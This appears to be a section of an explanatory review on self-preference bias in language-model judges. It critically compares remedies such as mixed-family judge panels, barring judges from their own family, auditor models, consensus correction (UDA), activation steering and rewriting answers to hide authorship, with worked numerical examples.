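The researchers conclude that a panel reduces self-preference without eliminating it. On code, the ratio fell significantly for four of the five models, but none of the changes on instructions was statistically significant. Two of the four reductions may not be improvements. Gemma 3 27B was nearly neutral towards its own code, and the panel's ratio of 0.41 is much further from the neutral value of 1. The panel probably caught more of the Gemma and Llama failures because they were easier to spot.

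The remaining 4.18 for GPT-5 can't come from GPT-5's vote alone. The panel passes a failed test only when at least three of its five judges do, so at least two judges besides GPT-5 made the same mistake each time. Pombal and colleagues found such shared mistakes directly. On code tests that every respondent had failed, the judges agreed more than chance predicts about which ones to pass (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.154, and 0.308 on instructions).

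They also compared all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges to find out which work best. They report that the members' accuracy matters most and the number of families matters less. Their regression doesn't support this. It predicts the average self-preference of the members judging alone, not the self-preference of their joint vote, and panels with more accurate members had higher average self-preference. How many families a panel needs remains an open question.

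Another proposal is to drop the criteria on which judges disagree most. This lowered self-preference on instruction-following tasks, but it would be a mistake in the case of the father's secret. Judges with different values will disagree about "respects the father's wish", so the filter would remove the criteria that address the dilemma and keep the ones about clarity.

A panel of five judges needs five times as many calls as a single judge, though the rotation used in *CyclicJudge* can spread a fixed number of calls across the judges.

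### Keeping a judge away from its own family

An evaluator can bar each judge from grading any model in its family. This removes the part of the effect that comes from authorship, unless the judge has relatives that the family name doesn't reveal. There is no direct test of how much this rule improves a ranking. The closest evidence is the rebuilt reference panel on the medical benchmark, which mattered only for the two GPT judges.

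Barring judges from grading their own family's answers can put a family at a disadvantage on the agreement part. Suppose again that 90% of family H's answers and 50% of family P's put the promise first. The H judge adds 2 points to such answers, and the P judge adds 2 to the others. When both judges grade everything, each family gets an average bonus of 1 point. With the bar in place, only the P judge grades H's answers, and it adds an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. Only the H judge grades P's answers, and it adds an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Family P now leads by 0.8 points because the bar removed the only judge that favored H's usual priority. With more families on the panel, H's loss would usually be smaller.

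Barring judges from grading their own family also means that different models face different judges, so a family whose own judge is strict benefits from the rule. The evaluator can correct for this by estimating each judge's strictness from answers that several judges graded. In pairwise comparison, the rule excludes the judges of both families, which leaves a four-family panel with only two judges for each pair.

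A cheaper way to involve another family is to have it check the first judge's work. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave a second model the reasoning and verdict of a Qwen2.5-72B judge and asked it for a final answer. The questions contained misleading cues, such as a claim that experts favour a wrong option. With that claim, accuracy was 0.665 without a check, 0.740 with a Qwen model as the checker and 0.828 with GPT-4o.

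It was hard to predict which model would be the best auditor. Kimi K2.5 was the most resistant to most of the cues when it answered alone, but as an auditor it scored only 0.400 on questions that claimed majority support for a wrong option. When the cue was the user's own opinion, auditing by GPT-4o slightly lowered the score (0.640, against 0.655 without a check), while auditing by GLM-5 raised it to 0.890. Wang and colleagues did not test self-preference, and most of their questions had correct answers. An auditor of moral advice might simply replace the first judge's ranking of values with its own.

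### Testing a judge on equally good answers

Comparing each judge with the others on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, shows which judges to distrust. This requires every judge to grade every answer, and it doesn't separate the effect of having written an answer from the effect of agreeing with it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a judge with itself.

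They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. The judge then compared its own answer with an equally good one in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own both times. For the baseline, they had it compare pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the judge chose the target both times. The measure is

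self-preference = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing the target)

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

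The baseline that Yang and colleagues use corrects for position bias. They say it also removes a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, but as defined it can't. Each pair appears in the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge that makes the same choice in both orders picks the target exactly once, whatever its preferences. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself, as will one that puts promises first and gives advice to match, so the measure includes the agreement part.

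It also depends on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate as equally good. Three human experts checked 1,000 of the harder answers, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers say they kept the two scoring models' families out of the test, but it included two Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

The results by request type are unreliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has a self-preference of 12.4 points overall, but between 33.6 and 54.0 points on each of the three types that make up 86% of the requests. These figures are very hard to reconcile, so they can't show whether open-ended requests increase the bias.

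To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer picked on at least three of the five won. They reasoned that a single familiar feature would then be less likely to sway the whole verdict. Across four judges with high self-preference, measured self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the mean. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably help and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

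Part of the gain may come from a change of format. The paper describes the original method once as a direct choice between two answers and once as scoring each answer separately. Judges could still identify clearly better answers with the new method, but the new method takes more computation. It also ranks values implicitly, since it weights the five qualities equally and none of them concerns promises or family. A judge can still favor advice it agrees with by rating it more logical.

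### Adjusting scores towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores after the judge has voted. Ten models answered 500 prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and all ten judged pairs of the answers. The win rate each judge gave its own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the rate the other judges gave those answers.

These percentages are relative. GLM-4-Flash, at +90%, gave itself a win rate of 0.34 against an average of 0.18, a difference of 16 percentage points. GPT-4o, at −38%, gave itself 0.26 against an average of 0.42. Guesswork pulls any win rate towards 0.5, so it could explain some of GLM-4-Flash's excess, but it can't explain GPT-4o's result, which moved away from 0.5.

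The method starts from Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating R changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. UDA adds a small neural network that compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If a candidate closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network can lower K or soften the result. Zhang and colleagues trained it without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

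With UDA, the spread between judges' ratings on 100 new prompts with human labels fell by 63.4%, and the judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Self-preference ranged from −15% to +4%, compared with −21% to +56% before. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, higher than the corrected judges, so averaging is the better choice for an evaluator who can run all ten. UDA might help an evaluator who can run only one, after about eight hours of training on a single graphics card.

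Agreement between judges is a poor sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the network's information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed more closely, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.510. The researchers call this a "false consensus". They also warn that the method can over-correct good judges such as GPT-4o and will not remove a bias that most judges share.

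Their simplified mathematical model shows why. It assumes that the correction moves each judge's error part of the way towards the average error:

new error = α × old error + (1 − α) × average error

Suppose three judges overrate promise-keeping advice by 4, 2 and 3 points. With α = 0.5, the errors become 3.5, 2.5 and 3, and the average is still 3. Errors of 4, −4 and 0 would become 2, −2 and 0. UDA can therefore reduce authorship credit, which differs from judge to judge, and the effect of values that only a few judges hold, but it leaves the effect of shared values in place.

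The correction can also suppress useful disagreement. On the human-labelled prompts, it raised the correlation between Claude 3.5's ratings and the consensus from −0.22 to 0.18. That judge was probably wrong on general requests, but for a moral dilemma, nobody could tell from the correlation alone whether it was wrong.

### Changing the judge's internal states

Activation steering adds a fixed pattern of activity to a model's internal states as it runs. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used it on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. A panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which summary was better, so the researchers could tell when Llama's votes for its own summaries were justified.

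The researchers found the pattern by averaging the judge's internal states over its unbiased verdicts and subtracting the average over its biased ones. They also tried a direction optimised on fewer examples. The table gives the percentage of the judge's original votes that each treatment reversed. A good treatment would reverse only the votes in the first column of figures.

| Treatment | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Votes for the rival that the panel shared |
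|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about bias in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Further training on preferred verdicts | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged direction, authors labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Averaged direction, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimised direction, authors labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |

Steering reversed up to 97% of the unjustified votes, but the averaged direction also reversed about nine in ten of the justified ones, so it mostly made the judge vote for the other model. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, a judge that casts 300 unjustified votes for itself, 400 justified votes for itself and 300 correct votes for the rival starts with 700 correct verdicts. Steering with the averaged direction and hidden authors would correct 291 of the unjustified votes but keep only 52 of the justified ones and 231 of the correct votes for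 the rival, leaving 574 correct verdicts. Further training would correct 147 and keep 356 and 276, leaving 779, though that figure may be too high if the training examples included the test pairs. The reminder's odd result suggests that something other than self-preference, perhaps position bias, was also changing the verdicts.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, so only the developers of a closed judge can use it on that judge. For value-laden answers, it can't separate a preference for the author from agreement with the answer, because the panel decides which votes count as unjustified. If the panel ranks the siblings first, the steering pattern will partly encode that preference.

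### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing authors' names stops a judge from reacting to a label, but the judge can still react to the text. The synonym swaps that Mahbub and Feng tested go further by changing the text. They take little effort, and an evaluator could use them with closed judges too, though all the models Mahbub and Feng list are open-weight.

The swap targets the part of the effect that comes from authorship, along with any preference for familiar wording. It leaves the recommendation unchanged, so a judge that puts promises first will still give promise-keeping advice its 2 points. Stronger rewriting may make agreement with the recommendation count for more, as Mahbub and Feng suspected when each judge rewrote its rival's answer. A neutral third model could rewrite both answers instead, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the style experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

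Rewriting is riskier for moral advice than for reading-comprehension questions. Changing "you should tell them" to "you could tell them" alters the advice, and removing a caveat can make a hesitant answer sound certain. An evaluator would need people to check that each edited answer still recommends the same thing with the same force.

### Declaring the trade-off

None of these methods reliably removes the agreement part, because they do not settle which values should count. If the evaluator states a standard, such as putting promises before openness, the 0.8 points count as correct grading, and readers who reject the standard can see how it affected the results.

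The standard can still be wrong. Suppose another evaluator declares that the siblings come first, and the judge adds 2 points to answers that follow this rule. Only 10% of the judge's own answers qualify, against 50% of the others, so its own answers score 0.3 points lower (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3) instead of 1.3 points higher. The judge adds the 0.5 points for authorship under both rules, so the evaluator still needs a separate remedy for them. Publishing a ranking under each rule would show how much a model's place depends on the rule.
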